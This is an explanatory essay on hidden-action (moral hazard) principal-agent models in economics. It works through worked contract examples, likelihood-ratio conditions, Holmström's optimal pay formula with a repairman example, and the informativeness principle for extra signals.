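# Hidden-action principal-agent models, and when a team's expected reward can stand in for its distribution of outcomes

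## What is a hidden-action problem?

A hidden-action problem arises when one party pays another to do some work, cannot observe how hard the other works, and sees only a result that depends partly on effort and partly on luck. Economists call the first party the principal, the second the agent, and the problem itself moral hazard, an old insurance term. An insurer cannot see whether a policyholder locks the door at night, only whether a burglary took place. A landowner with a poor harvest cannot tell whether to blame the sharecropper or the weather. In *The Economic Theory of Agency*, Ross (1973) defined an agent broadly as someone who acts for a principal, or represents her, in some domain of decisions, so nearly every employment contract contains an element of agency. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) adds newer cases,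 such as a brand that pays an influencer according to how well a post does, or a company that pays for an AI agent's marketing work by the profit it brings in instead of by the token.

In the classic models, effort changes the probability of every possible outcome. Much recent research on teams uses only one number for each set of people who work, the principal's expected reward. Whether that number is enough depends on what a contract has to achieve, which is easiest to see with a single agent.

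### Who moves when, and what a contract can mention

The agent chooses one action from a list, which in the simplest case has two entries, effort and no effort. Action i costs him cᵢ, and at least one action costs nothing. Each action leads to outcomes by chance, with qᵢⱼ as the probability of outcome j under action i. Outcome j is worth a reward rⱼ to the principal. A contract is a rule, fixed in advance, that gives the agent's payment tⱼ for each outcome j. Events then run in this order:

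1. The principal offers a contract.
2. The agent accepts it or walks away.
3. If he accepts, he chooses an action and bears its cost.
4. Chance picks the outcome, and both parties see it.
5. The principal pays what the contract prescribes for that outcome.

The agent acts before he knows how chance will affect the outcome, so he cannot wait to see whether the project will succeed without him. The principal must keep to the contract she offered. Stole (1993) points out in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts* that once the agent has done the work, both may prefer to replace a risky contract with a fixed payment. An agent who foresaw this would have less reason to work, so the basic model rules out such renegotiation.

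The contract ties payments to outcomes because a court must be able to enforce it. *Moral Hazard*, a textbook chapter (Rasmusen, 2005), gives the example of a client who promises a barber $50 if the haircut is especially good and $10 otherwise, which no court could enforce. Similarly, an employer may know that a worker is slacking but be unable to prove it. The model therefore requires an outcome that both parties can observe and a court can verify, and it assumes that effort does not meet both conditions.

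If effort passed the test, the principal could use what economists call a forcing contract, which pays the agent for the right action and penalises him for any other. She could do just as well if there were no luck involved, since she could then read the agent's effort off the result and pay him accordingly. The difficulty begins when the same outcome can follow from different actions. It also needs a conflict of interest. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, name conflicting objectives and private information as the two basic ingredients of incentive problems, and either one alone is harmless. (They separate hidden action from hidden knowledge, where the agent knows something about his own costs or abilities that the principal does not. In a pure hidden-action model both sides know the costs and the probabilities, and the principal lacks only a view of the choice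 itself.)

### What the two sides want

The expected value of a gamble is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability, so a gamble with a 0.8 chance of paying 100 and otherwise nothing has an expected value of 80. A risk-neutral person cares only about expected money and is indifferent between this gamble and a sure 80. A risk-averse person prefers the sure 80, and would even accept somewhat less than 80 instead of the gamble.

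Under action i, the principal's expected reward is Rᵢ and the expected payment is Tᵢ, the sum of qᵢⱼtⱼ over all outcomes j. If both parties are risk neutral, the agent's net gain is Tᵢ − cᵢ and the principal's is Rᵢ − Tᵢ. These add up to Rᵢ − cᵢ, which does not depend on the payment. For a given action, the payment therefore only determines how the total gain is divided, but it also affects the size of that total by influencing which action the agent chooses.

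The principal's contract must satisfy two constraints. The incentive constraint requires the intended action to be at least as good for the agent as any other: Tᵢ − cᵢ ≥ Tₖ − cₖ for every alternative k. The participation constraint requires the agent to do at least as well under the contract as he would by refusing it. When two actions are equally good for the agent, most models assume he takes the one the principal prefers, because a tiny extra payment would make him prefer it anyway.

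Many models add limited liability, under which payments to the agent cannot be negative, so he never owes the principal money. If refusing the contract would leave him with nothing, he is always willing to participate, because he can accept, choose the costless action and lose nothing.

The first best is the best arrangement when effort is observable, and the second best is the best arrangement when effort is hidden. Rasmusen defines the cost of the agency problem as the difference in welfare between them.

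When there are several agents, whether effort is worthwhile for one can depend on whether the others are working. The models therefore require the agents' choices to form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent would gain by changing only their own choice. Each agent's incentive constraint holds the others' choices fixed.

### An example with one agent

Suppose a project is worth 100 to the principal if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It succeeds with probability 0.8 if the agent makes an effort and 0.3 if he does not. Effort costs him 10. Both parties are risk neutral, the agent gives up no other income by taking the job, and limited liability holds.

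Effort is worth having, since it raises the expected reward from 30 to 80 at a cost of 10. A principal who could see the agent's effort would pay exactly 10 for it and keep an expected 70. If she cannot see it and pays a flat wage of 10, the agent takes the money and stays idle, leaving her with an expected 20. She would do better to pay nothing and expect 30.

She can also pay a bonus t for success and nothing for failure. The agent then expects 0.8t − 10 if he works and 0.3t if he does not. He is willing to work when

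0.8t − 10 ≥ 0.3t, that is, when t ≥ 10/(0.8 − 0.3) = 20.

The smallest bonus that induces effort is therefore 20, twice the cost of the effort. Effort raises the agent's chance of getting the bonus from 30% to 80%, and that extra 0.5 chance has to be worth at least 10 to him. Paying for failure would not help the principal. The agent's incentive depends on the gap between the two payments, so she would have to raise the payment for success by the same amount to preserve it.

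| Arrangement | Does the agent work? | Expected reward | Expected pay | Agent's gain after effort | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | No | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Effort visible, wage of 10 | Yes | 80 | 10 | 0 | 70 |
| Effort hidden, bonus of 20 | Yes | 80 | 16 | 6 | 64 |

Economists call the agent's 6 a rent, meaning a payment above what he needs to be willing to do the job. If q₁ and q₀ are the chances of success with and without effort and c is the cost of effort, the rent is c·q₀/(q₁ − q₀). If success were impossible without effort, q₀ and the rent would both be zero, and a bonus of 12.5 would be enough, for an expected payment of 10.

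In this example, hiding the action does not reduce the total gain. The agent works and the two parties together gain 70, as in the first best, but 6 of it goes to the agent instead of the principal. With other numbers, the total can fall. If the chance of success without effort is 0.6 and nothing else changes, effort adds 20 to the expected reward and still costs 10, so it is still worth making. But the bonus has to rise to 10/0.2 = 50, which raises expected pay to 40 and leaves the principal with 40, when she could have 60 by offering no incentive. She therefore offers none, the agent makes no effort, and the parties miss a net gain of 10. Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo (2016), in *Moral Hazard*, list this tension between incentives and rents among the main trade-offs of the principal-agent model, along with the tension between incentives and risk sharing.

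### Selling the project to the agent

Without limited liability, the rent disappears. In the original example, the principal could sell the project to the agent for 70 and let him keep the 100 if it succeeds. The agent then expects 80 − 10 − 70 = 0 if he works and 30 − 70 = −40 if he stays idle, so he is just willing to buy the project, and he works once he has it. The principal receives 70 for certain, as much as she could have made by watching him.

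In general, an agent who pays a fixed price k for the whole reward expects Rᵢ − k − cᵢ from action i. Since k is the same whatever he does, he picks the action with the largest Rᵢ − cᵢ, which is also the best for the two of them together. The outcome still depends on luck, and the principal still cannot see what he does, but this no longer matters to her because she receives k regardless.

Harris and Raviv (1979), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information*, proved a stronger version. Any contract with a risk-neutral agent, even one based on effort reported by a perfect monitor, can be replaced by one that needs no monitor and leaves neither side worse off. If the principal expects to keep an amount k under the original contract, the new one gives her k for certain and lets the agent keep everything above it. A certain k is at least as good for her as a gamble with the same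 average. The agent could behave exactly as before and expect the same income, so he changes his behaviour only if he gains by it. A principal should therefore spend nothing on supervising a risk-neutral agent who can pay for the project.

Such agents are not common. Rasmusen calls the arrangement "selling the store" and gives the example of a Broadway producer who buys out his investors. He says it may fail because the producer cannot afford the price or is too risk-averse to want to bear all the risk, which are the reasons producers go to investors in the first place.

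The first obstacle is limited liability. The sale in the example amounts to paying the agent 30 for success and −70 for failure, and he may not have 70 to lose. The principal could eliminate his rent with a smaller charge. If she charges him 6 at the start and then offers the old bonus of 20, he gets 14 for success and −6 for failure. His expected pay is then 10, his incentive to work is unchanged, and his rent is gone. So the rent of 6 in the table exists only because the agent cannot put up 6 of his own. The full sale has the advantage of working for any list of actions, however long, because the agent then weighs the entire reward against the entire cost.

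Risk aversion is a separate obstacle that remains even if the agent is rich. After the cost of effort, buying at 70 gives him an 80% chance of gaining 20 and a 20% chance of losing 80, which averages to zero. A risk-averse agent prefers a certain zero, so he refuses. The principal must lower the price to persuade him, and the money she gives up is a cost of hidden action, because if she could see his effort, she could pay him a flat wage and carry the risk herself. When effort is hidden, a flat wage still protects him fully but gives him no reason to work. In 1979, Bengt Holmström worked out how the best contract balances protecting the agent from risk with giving him a reason to work.

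In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) lists three cases in which the principal loses nothing by not seeing the agent's effort. The agent may be risk-neutral, luck may play no part in the outcome, or some outcomes may be impossible if the agent does what he should. Rasmusen's Broadway producer can illustrate the third case. A hit brings in 500 if he is honest and 100 if he has embezzled, while a flop loses 100 either way. Revenue of exactly 100 therefore proves theft, and the investors can attach a severe penalty to it without exposing an honest producer to any risk. Few real outcomes show so clearly what the agent did.

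Outside these special cases, hidden action matters only if the model includes risk aversion or limited liability. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) assumes a risk-averse agent expressly because the problem can otherwise be avoided. Computer scientists usually rely on limited liability instead. They assume everyone is risk neutral and forbid negative payments, which, as Dütting and colleagues remark in their survey, rules out "trivial but unrealistic solutions". The choice matters for teams because a risk-neutral agent paid a fixed share of the reward judges his actions only by expected reward and cost, while a risk-averse agent also cares how his pay is spread around its average.

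### Where the models come from

Ross and James Mirrlees laid the foundations in the 1970s. Ross made the agent's fee depend on the payoff alone and traced the problem to the difficulty of monitoring what the agent does. Mirrlees, in papers from 1974 to 1976, treated the agent as choosing a probability distribution over outcomes, instead of tracking the random events behind each result. Holmström's 1979 paper used that formulation to describe the second-best contract and to establish when extra information about effort can improve it. His 1982 paper turned to teams. Mirrlees had also shown that the standard calculus method for solving such problems could fail. Grossman and Hart (1983), in *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*, gave an alternative that separately finds the cheapest way to induce each action. In 2006 the computer scientists Moshe Babaioff, Michal Feldman and Noam Nisan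 studied teams in which each member either works or does not, on a project that either succeeds or fails. Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2022) studied the same setting in *Multi-Agent Contracts*. They write f(S) for the probability of success when exactly the agents in S work. They set the value of success to 1, so f(S) is also the principal's expected reward.

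## How does hidden effort shape the outcomes that the principal sees?

A harvest depends on the farmer's work and on the weather, and economists model this in two ways. In the state formulation, which Ross used, the outcome is a function x(a, θ) of the agent's action a and a random state θ, such as the weather, that neither party controls. Mirrlees's distribution formulation drops θ and gives, for each action, the probability F(x, a) that the outcome is x or less.

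### From states to probabilities

For a given action a, the distribution function F(x, a) is the total probability of the states in which the outcome would be x or less.

For example, a project might succeed with probability 0.8 if the agent works and 0.3 if he does not. Let θ be a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Suppose the project succeeds when θ is above 0.2 if he works, but only when θ is above 0.7 if he does not. This gives the right probabilities and also specifies when effort matters. The project fails whatever he does 20% of the time, succeeds whatever he does 30% of the time, and depends on his effort the remaining 50% of the time.

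The probabilities alone do not determine that account. Suppose instead that a working agent succeeds when θ is below 0.8 and an idle one when θ is above 0.7. The chances of success are still 0.8 and 0.3, but when θ is above 0.8 the project now succeeds only if the agent stays idle. Any contract would have the same effect in both cases, because pay depends only on the outcome and the agent acts before he learns θ. If he learned θ first, the difference would matter, because he would work only in the states where work helps. Hart and Holmström point out in *The theory of contracts* that even then he is choosing a plan for what to do in each state, and every plan produces some distribution of outcomes.

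Holmström preferred Mirrlees's version for a mathematical reason. In the state formulation, a little more effort changes the outcome, which changes the payment, so working out the agent's gain requires the slope of the payment rule. But the payment rule is the unknown, and the best one may have jumps. In the distribution formulation the payments stay where they are and effort changes the weights on them. If u is the agent's utility from money and p(x|a) the density of outcomes, he maximises

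∫ u(t(x)) p(x|a) dx − c(a),

and the only slopes needed are those of p and c with respect to effort.

### From probabilities back to states

In a note to his 1979 paper, Holmström wrote that it is always possible to go from states to distributions, "while the reverse is not always true". Hart and Holmström later called the two formulations equivalent. A simple construction supports their equivalence when the outcome is a single number.

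Let θ be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and let x(a, θ) = F⁻¹(θ|a) be the smallest outcome at which F(x, a) is at least θ. This definition also works where F jumps, as it does when there are only a few possible outcomes. A θ of 0.5 gives the median outcome under action a, and a θ of 0.9 gives an outcome that at most one result in ten exceeds. The outcome is x or less exactly when θ is at most F(x, a), which happens with probability F(x, a) because θ is uniform, so x(a, θ) has the original distribution. Conlon (2009), in the *Supplement to "Two New Conditions Supporting the First-Order Approach"*, extends the method to two signals by drawing the first from its own distribution and the second from its distribution given the first.

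Holmström's remark is therefore too pessimistic about whether some state formulation exists, though it is right about recovering the original technology. The constructed θ only ranks luck from worst to best, and need not match the weather or anything else in the world. The constructed function may also lack a convenient form, such as diminishing returns to effort in every state, so Conlon has to check that property separately.

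The property that effort improves outcomes does carry over in both directions between the state-by-state description and the distribution F. If more effort never lowers the outcome in any state, it never raises F, the chance that the outcome is at or below x. Conversely, differentiating F(x(a, θ), a) = θ shows that the slope of the constructed x with respect to effort is −Fₐ/p, where Fₐ is the slope of F with respect to effort. So if effort lowers F at every x, it raises the constructed outcome at every θ.

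### What more effort does to the odds

With a finite list of actions and outcomes, the distribution formulation is the table q of the single-agent model, with a row for each action and a column for each outcome. The agent picks a row and bears its cost. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Algorithmic Contract Theory*, note that the table is also called the agent's technology. *Optimism, overconfidence, and moral hazard* (2023) calls effort "just an index", since the agent in its model cares only about the distribution and what it costs him.

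The table does not require that harder work lead to better results, so economists usually add one or more of three conditions, each of which has different implications.

**First-order stochastic dominance** requires that more effort never lowers the chance of a reward of at least x, for any x, and raises it for some x. If a′ is a greater effort than a, then F(x, a′) ≤ F(x, a) for every x, with strict inequality for some x. More effort therefore raises the expected reward and the expected value of anything else that increases with the reward. Pay aside, a principal thus prefers more effort whatever her attitude to risk.

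Even when effort produces a dominant distribution of outcomes, a better outcome can be weaker evidence of effort. Hart and Holmström give the example of a two-humped distribution that effort shifts to the right. Suppose an idle agent's results cluster tightly around 0 and 10, and effort adds 1 to every result, so a working agent's results cluster around 1 and 11. A result of 1 then suggests that the agent worked, while a result of 10 suggests that the agent was idle, although 10 is worth far more.

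**The monotone likelihood ratio property** rules this out. It requires that the ratio of an outcome's probability under greater effort to its probability under less effort never falls as the outcome improves. (With continuous effort, the same must hold for pₐ/p, the proportional change in the density as effort rises.) A better outcome is then never worse evidence of greater effort, and Stole shows that the best contract pays more for better outcomes, provided the usual calculus method is valid.

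The property implies dominance, meaning that greater effort raises the chance of exceeding any given outcome level. Each row of the table adds up to 1, so the ratio must start below 1 and end above it, unless the rows are identical. Greater effort therefore moves probability from lower outcomes to higher ones.

A weaker condition is sometimes enough. *The Form of Incentive Contracts* (Poblete and Spulber, 2011) studies risk-neutral parties with limited liability, under contracts where neither party receives less when the outcome improves. It assumes only that, among projects that have reached a given level, those with a harder-working agent are less likely to stop there. The best contract is then a form of debt, in which the principal takes everything up to a threshold and the agent keeps the rest.

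**Concavity of the distribution function** is a condition of diminishing returns. The chance of exceeding any given outcome must rise with effort, but by less and less. Many economists call the same condition convexity of the distribution function, because if 1 − F is concave in effort then F is convex:

F(x, λa + (1 − λ)a′) ≤ λF(x, a) + (1 − λ)F(x, a′), for any λ between 0 and 1.

It justifies a shortcut called the first-order approach, which checks only that the agent cannot gain from a small change in effort. To see how the shortcut can fail, suppose effort levels 0, 1 and 2 cost the agent 0, 1 and 2 and give success with probability 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. A bonus of 3.33 for success is enough to keep him from dropping from level 2 to level 1, because level 2 raises his chance of earning it by 0.3. But compared with level 0, level 2 adds only 0.4 × 3.33 = 1.33 to his expected pay and costs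 him 2, so he chooses level 0. The bonus has to be 5 to prevent this. If the first increase in effort raised the probability of success more than the second, as with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, a bonus large enough to keep him from dropping to level 1 would also keep him from dropping to level 0.

The same reasoning works with more outcomes if pay never falls as results improve, which the likelihood ratio property helps ensure. The agent receives each increase in pay with the probability of reaching that outcome or a better one. If all these probabilities show diminishing returns to effort, so does his expected utility from pay.

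Hart and Holmström found the combination of the two conditions "economically rather peculiar". They knew of no family of distributions that satisfies both and comes from a technology as ordinary as x = a + θ. *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard* (Azevedo and Wolff, 2025) shows that the shortcut is often valid without concavity, provided that the likelihood ratio property and some technical assumptions hold and the agent's alternative to the job is good enough. In an example with normally distributed output and an agent who starts with $50,000, the shortcut fails when the alternative is worth −$1,000 but works at every positive value the paper illustrates. An agent with poor alternatives gets a harsh contract that pays nothing for low output, and may give up, as in the example above. When the agent has a better alternative, the principal has to make the intended effort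 more attractive.

### Two jobs with the same average

Suppose a month's sales are worth 0, 5 or 10 to the principal. If the salesman shirks, he waits for orders to come in. In one job, working means calling on regular customers, which usually brings in 5. In another, it means courting a single large client, whom he either wins or loses.

| Action | Chance of 0 | Chance of 5 | Chance of 10 | Average | Chance of at least 5 |
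|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirking | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Calling on regulars | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Courting a large client | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |

Both kinds of work double the average result, and both dominate shirking because they make a result of at least 5, and a result of 10, more likely. Their likelihood ratios are quite different. For calling on regulars, the likelihood ratio of work to shirking is 1/3 at a result of 0 and 2 at both 5 and 10. The monotone likelihood ratio property holds, but a result of 10 is no stronger evidence of work than a result of 5, even though it is worth twice as much.

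For courting a large client, the ratios for results of 0, 5 and 10 are 5/6, 0 and 5, so the property fails. A result of 0 is only slightly more typical of a shirker than of a worker. A result of 5 proves that the salesman shirked, because courting the client never produces it. An observer who initially thought work and shirking equally likely would put the chance of work at 45% after a result of 0, 0% after 5 and 83% after 10. In the other job, those chances would be 25%, 67% and 67%.

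Unlike this observer, the principal already knows which action her contract makes best for the agent, as Hart and Holmström stress. She uses the ratios when she designs the contract, to decide which results to reward. If work costs the salesman 1, both parties are risk neutral and payments cannot be negative, the cheapest contract that gets him to call on regulars costs her 2 on average. A bonus of 2.5 for a result of 10 gets him to court the large client, at an average cost of 1.25. The two kinds of work bring in the same expected reward, but effort is cheaper to induce when good results are stronger evidence of it.

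When the job is to court the client, the best contract for a risk-averse agent can pay less for 5 than for 0. Stole draws the same conclusion from a similar table, but adds that the agent may be able to throw output away. A salesman with a middling month would then cancel his orders and report a bad month, because the contract pays more for it.

What the principal can infer from a result also depends on which other actions the agent could have taken. If the same salesman could choose among all three actions, the principal could conclude from a result of 5 that he had not courted the large client, but not whether he had spent the month calling on regulars.

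### When some results are impossible

Holmström gives an example in which the outcome can prove that the agent shirked. The outcome is x = a + z, where a is the agent's effort and z is luck, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Suppose the principal is risk-neutral, the agent is risk-averse, and the first-best effort is 0.5. If the agent supplies that effort, the outcome lies between 0.5 and 1.5. If he supplies only 0.4, the outcome lies between 0.4 and 1.4, and with probability 0.1 it falls below 0.5, which proves that he shirked. In general, if his effort falls short by d, the principal can detect it with probability d.

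The principal can therefore pay the same flat wage as if she saw his effort, and attach a harsh penalty to any outcome below 0.5. If each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, reducing effort from 0.5 by d saves the agent at most d·c′(0.5), where c′(0.5) is the marginal cost of effort at that level, but triggers the penalty with probability d. Any penalty that lowers his utility by more than c′(0.5) therefore deters him. Like the honest Broadway producer, he bears no risk if he does his part, so both parties do as well as in the first best.

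Both effort levels can produce results from 0.5 to 1.4, and the density in that range is the same for both. A result of 1.4 is therefore no better evidence than a result of 0.5 that the agent supplied effort of 0.5 rather than 0.4, even though it is worth nearly three times as much. The principal can learn which effort he supplied only from results outside this range.

A flat wage with a fine for a result of 5 would also work for the salesman who should court the large client, provided he has something to lose. If the principal can only withhold his wage, he loses it just 30% of the time when he shirks, so a risk-neutral salesman whose effort costs him 1 needs a wage of at least 3.33 to make working worthwhile. The bonus for a result of 10 costs the principal much less.

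Holmström excluded such cases from the main analysis by assuming, in effect, that every action has the same range of possible outcomes. Even then, a very bad result can come close to proving that the agent slacked. If outcomes follow a normal distribution and slacking lowers the average by one standard deviation, a result at least two standard deviations below the intended average is seven times as likely when the agent slacks. A result at least four standard deviations below is about 43 times as likely. Stole reproduces Mirrlees's argument that a principal with unlimited punishments can therefore get as near as she likes to the first best, by punishing ever rarer results ever more severely. Holmström avoided this too, by keeping payments within bounds set by the parties' wealth.

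### Value and evidence

An outcome thus has two roles. It is worth something to the principal, and it is evidence about what the agent did. The algebra keeps them apart. Written out outcome by outcome, the incentive constraint for a risk-neutral agent is

Σⱼ (qᵢⱼ − qₖⱼ) tⱼ ≥ cᵢ − cₖ,

and the rewards rⱼ do not appear in it. If the large client were worth 1,000 instead of 10, the principal would gain far more from the salesman's work, but a bonus of 2.5 would still be enough to induce it. Rewards enter when she decides which action is worth paying for.

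Hart and Holmström describe the link between output as a physical quantity and output as information as "very tenuous". With a risk-averse agent, the likelihood ratio determines how pay varies with the outcome. A linear contract instead ties pay to the outcome's value, whatever the outcome reveals about effort. This later allows an average to stand in for a whole row of the table. *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* (2025) separates output's two roles completely, with a principal who cares about true performance but can base pay only on a signal of it. A school that wants its pupils to learn but pays teachers by test scores is in this position.

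Outcomes serve as evidence of effort only when the agent has a limited menu of actions. *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems* (Georgiadis, Ravid and Szentes, 2022) lets the agent choose any distribution of outcomes, at a cost that changes smoothly and rises when he moves to a dominating distribution. Any given outcome is then more likely under some departures from the intended distribution and less likely under others, so it is not evidence of effort in any general sense. The contract instead compensates the agent for the marginal cost of making each outcome more likely. Pay also has to rise with output over the outcomes the principal wants. If a lower outcome paid more than a higher one, the agent would shift probability towards the lower one, earning more and saving effort. Real agents have some of this freedom. The paper cites studies of fund managers who change the riskiness of their portfolios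 and of salespeople who move sales from one pay period to another.

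## What does the best contract look like when the agent dislikes risk?

A principal who wants effort he can't observe from a risk-averse agent has to let the agent's pay vary with luck, and compensate the agent for that risk. Holmström derived a formula for the best such contract.

### The principal's problem

Let U(t) be the agent's utility from a payment t. He is risk-averse, so each extra dollar adds less to U than the one before. Effort a costs him c(a), measured in the same units of utility. The principal has a utility G from whatever she keeps, and she may be risk-averse or risk-neutral. She picks a payment rule t(x) and an intended effort a to maximise

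∫ G(x − t(x)) p(x|a) dx.

The participation constraint requires ∫ U(t(x)) p(x|a) dx − c(a) to be at least as much as the agent could get elsewhere. The incentive constraint requires that no other effort would give him more. If effort can take any value in a range, that is an infinite list of inequalities, so Holmström replaced the list with one equation, the first-order condition for the agent's own choice:

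∫ U(t(x)) pₐ(x|a) dx = c′(a).

The left side is the increase in the agent's expected utility from pay when he works a little harder, and the right side is the increase in his disutility from effort. Using this condition is called the first-order approach. It rules out only gains from small changes in effort, and Holmström wrote that he had to leave open whether it was valid.

### The pay formula

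Suppose the principal raises the payment at a single outcome x by a tiny amount ε. This has three effects:

- Her own expected utility falls by εG′(x − t)p.
- The agent's expected utility rises by εU′(t)p. Each unit of this is worth some amount λ to her, because it lets her pay less elsewhere without losing him.
- The agent's gain from extra effort changes by εU′(t)pₐ. Each unit of this is worth some amount μ to her, because it loosens the incentive constraint.

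Under the best contract no such change can help, so the loss must equal the two gains. Dividing by εU′(t)p gives Holmström's formula:

G′(x − t(x)) / U′(t(x)) = λ + μ · pₐ(x|a)/p(x|a).

The left side is the principal's cost of giving the agent one more unit of utility at outcome x, and it rises with his pay. If she could see his effort, the last term would vanish and this cost would be the same at every outcome. That is the condition for perfect risk sharing, and with a risk-neutral principal it means a flat wage. The last term contains the likelihood ratio in its continuous form, pₐ/p. The agent therefore receives more than he would under perfect risk sharing at outcomes that more effort makes more likely, and less at outcomes that it makes less likely.

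Holmström interprets the size of pₐ/p as a ratio of benefit to cost. The numerator measures how strongly a bonus or penalty at x affects the agent's incentive, and the denominator measures how often he will face it.

All this depends on μ being positive. The proof is short when the principal is risk-neutral. Total probability is always 1, so pₐ integrates to zero, and the left side of the first-order condition is the covariance between the agent's utility from pay and the ratio pₐ/p. This covariance must be positive because it equals c′(a), which is positive. It would be zero if μ were zero, because pay would be flat, and negative if μ were negative, because pay would fall as the evidence of effort improved. Holmström's proof also covers a risk-averse principal and uses the assumption that effort shifts outcomes upwards. He interprets μ > 0 to mean that the principal would like the agent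 to work harder, even under the best contract.

Perfect risk sharing is then impossible. It would require pₐ/p to be the same at every outcome. Since pₐ/p averages zero, it would have to be zero everywhere, which would mean effort had no effect.

When the formula gives a payment outside Holmström's limits, the contract pays the nearest limit instead. The lower limit matters most. If outcomes are normally distributed and pay has no lower limit, no contract satisfies the formula, because its right side is negative for very bad results and its left side can never be negative.

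### A repairman's pay

Holmström's example is a repairman whose effort a determines how long a machine is likely to run before it breaks down. The running time x, which is also the principal's reward, has an exponential distribution with mean a, so p(x|a) = (1/a)e^(−x/a). The principal is risk-neutral. The repairman's utility from a payment t is 2√t, and his disutility from effort is a².

For this distribution pₐ/p = (x − a)/a², so a machine that outlasts the intended average is evidence of effort. Since U′(t) = 1/√t, the formula becomes

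√t(x) = λ + μ(x − a)/a².

The first-order condition determines μ. If the repairman chooses effort a′ under a contract designed for a, the average running time is a′ and his expected payoff is 2λ + 2μ(a′ − a)/a² − a′². Its slope at a′ = a is 2μ/a² − 2a, which must be zero, so μ = a³. The payoff is a downward-curving parabola in a′, so a is his best choice and the first-order condition is sufficient in this example.

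With μ = a³, √t = λ + a(x − a). Its mean is λ, and its variance is a⁴ because the standard deviation of x is a. The mean of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance, so expected pay is λ² + a⁴. A flat wage of λ² would give the repairman the same utility from pay, so the extra a⁴ is what the principal pays him for bearing risk.

Her expected profit is then a − λ² − a⁴, and his expected utility is 2λ − a². Holmström treats λ as a given weight on the agent's utility and maximises the principal's profit plus λ times that utility, which comes to a + λ² − a⁴ − λa². Setting the slope with respect to a to zero gives

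4a³ + 2λa = 1.

If effort were visible, the a⁴ term would disappear and the condition would be 2λa = 1. With λ = 1/2, hidden effort is 1/2 and pay is (1/4 + x/2)², while visible effort is 1 and pay is a flat 1/4.

| | Effort visible, λ = 1/2 | Effort hidden, λ = 1/2 | Effort visible, agent's utility 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 1 | 1/2 | 0.76 |
| Expected pay | 1/4 | 5/16 | 0.44 |
| Principal's profit | 3/4 | 3/16 | 0.32 |
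| Agent's utility | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Profit plus half the agent's utility | 3/4 | 9/16 | 0.69 |

Holmström compares welfare of 3/4 with 9/16, in the bottom row of the first two columns. Welfare falls by 3/16, with 1/8 due to lower effort and 1/16 due to risk. But the repairman's utility differs between these columns, so they don't show how much a principal loses from hidden effort when she must match a fixed outside offer. The last column shows that if the repairman must get a utility of 3/4 either way, her profit falls from about 0.32 to 0.19 when she cannot observe his effort.

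Under this contract, the repairman gets less than the flat 1/4 whenever the machine fails before its average running time, which happens 63% of the time, but he never gets less than 1/16. In return, his pay rises at an increasing rate the longer the machine runs. Beyond a running time of 1.5, each extra unit of time costs the principal more than it earns her, so she would be better off if the machine stopped. Beyond about 2.9, which the machine reaches three times in a thousand, his total pay exceeds everything the machine has earned.

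This curve comes from the square root in his utility function. His utility from pay is a straight line in x, so the pay itself is the square of a straight line. If his utility were logarithmic, pay would be a straight line above some threshold and zero below it, like a stock option. Azevedo and Wolff find this shape for normal, Poisson and several other distributions, provided the first-order step is valid. So the best contract depends on fine details of both the agent's tastes and the technology. In his Nobel lecture, Holmström counted this against the model, because piece rates are common across jobs whose likelihood ratios almost certainly differ.

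### When is another signal worth having?

Suppose the machine has a second component, which the repairman cannot affect, and the machine stops when either component fails. Holmström compares a principal who sees only the running time with one who can also find out which component failed. The formula is the same as before, except that the density is now p(x, y|a), where y is the component that failed.

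In this example, both components last 1/2 on average when the repairman makes an effort of 1/2, and λ is still 1/2. If the principal cannot tell which component failed, she pays 4x², which costs her 1/2 on average. If she can tell, she pays x² when his component failed and (1/2 + x)² when the other one did. The repairman makes the same effort and has the same expected utility, but the average cost falls to 3/8. It would be 5/16 if the other component never failed. He receives more when the other component fails because the principal then learns only that his own lasted at least that long.

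The general result, called the informativeness principle, is that a further signal y has value exactly when it adds information about effort to what x already provides, which means that pₐ(x, y|a)/p(x, y|a) depends on y. Steven Shavell published a version in the same year, but the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) notes that he proved only that an informative signal has value, not that a signal with value must be informative.

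An uninformative signal y is useless because the principal can improve on any contract t(x, y) that uses it. For each x, the principal can replace the payments that depend on y by a single payment that gives the agent the same average utility. Effort does not affect how y is distributed once x is known, so the agent's expected utility from every effort level stays the same, and so does his choice. The new contract costs less on average because the principal no longer has to compensate him for the risk from y.

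The proof of the converse starts with the best contract based on x alone and a set of y-values that are better evidence of effort than the rest. At a given x, the principal pays slightly more when y falls in that set and slightly less when it does not, keeping average pay the same. As this gamble gets smaller, the harm to the agent from the added risk shrinks with the square of its size, while the added incentive shrinks only in proportion to its size. Since μ is positive, a stronger incentive benefits the principal, so a small enough gamble is always a net gain. Noise alone therefore never makes a signal worthless. Holmström concludes that even casual supervision has some value, as do random checks and investigations made only after bad results.

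A signal about luck is as useful as one about effort. If a storm destroys the crop, the harvest doesn't show how hard the farmhand worked, so his pay should fall no further than ordinary risk sharing requires. Similarly, if locking the door makes a burglary less likely but doesn't affect how much the burglar takes, the size of the loss is no evidence of carelessness. A risk-neutral insurer should then ignore it, charging the policyholder a fixed deductible and covering the rest of the loss, however large.

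The principle sets no minimum on a signal's value, so a principal may still do better to ignore one that is expensive to collect. The principle also assumes that she can use any payment rule. If she must use a simple form, such as a straight line, Holmström notes that an informative signal may not improve the contract.

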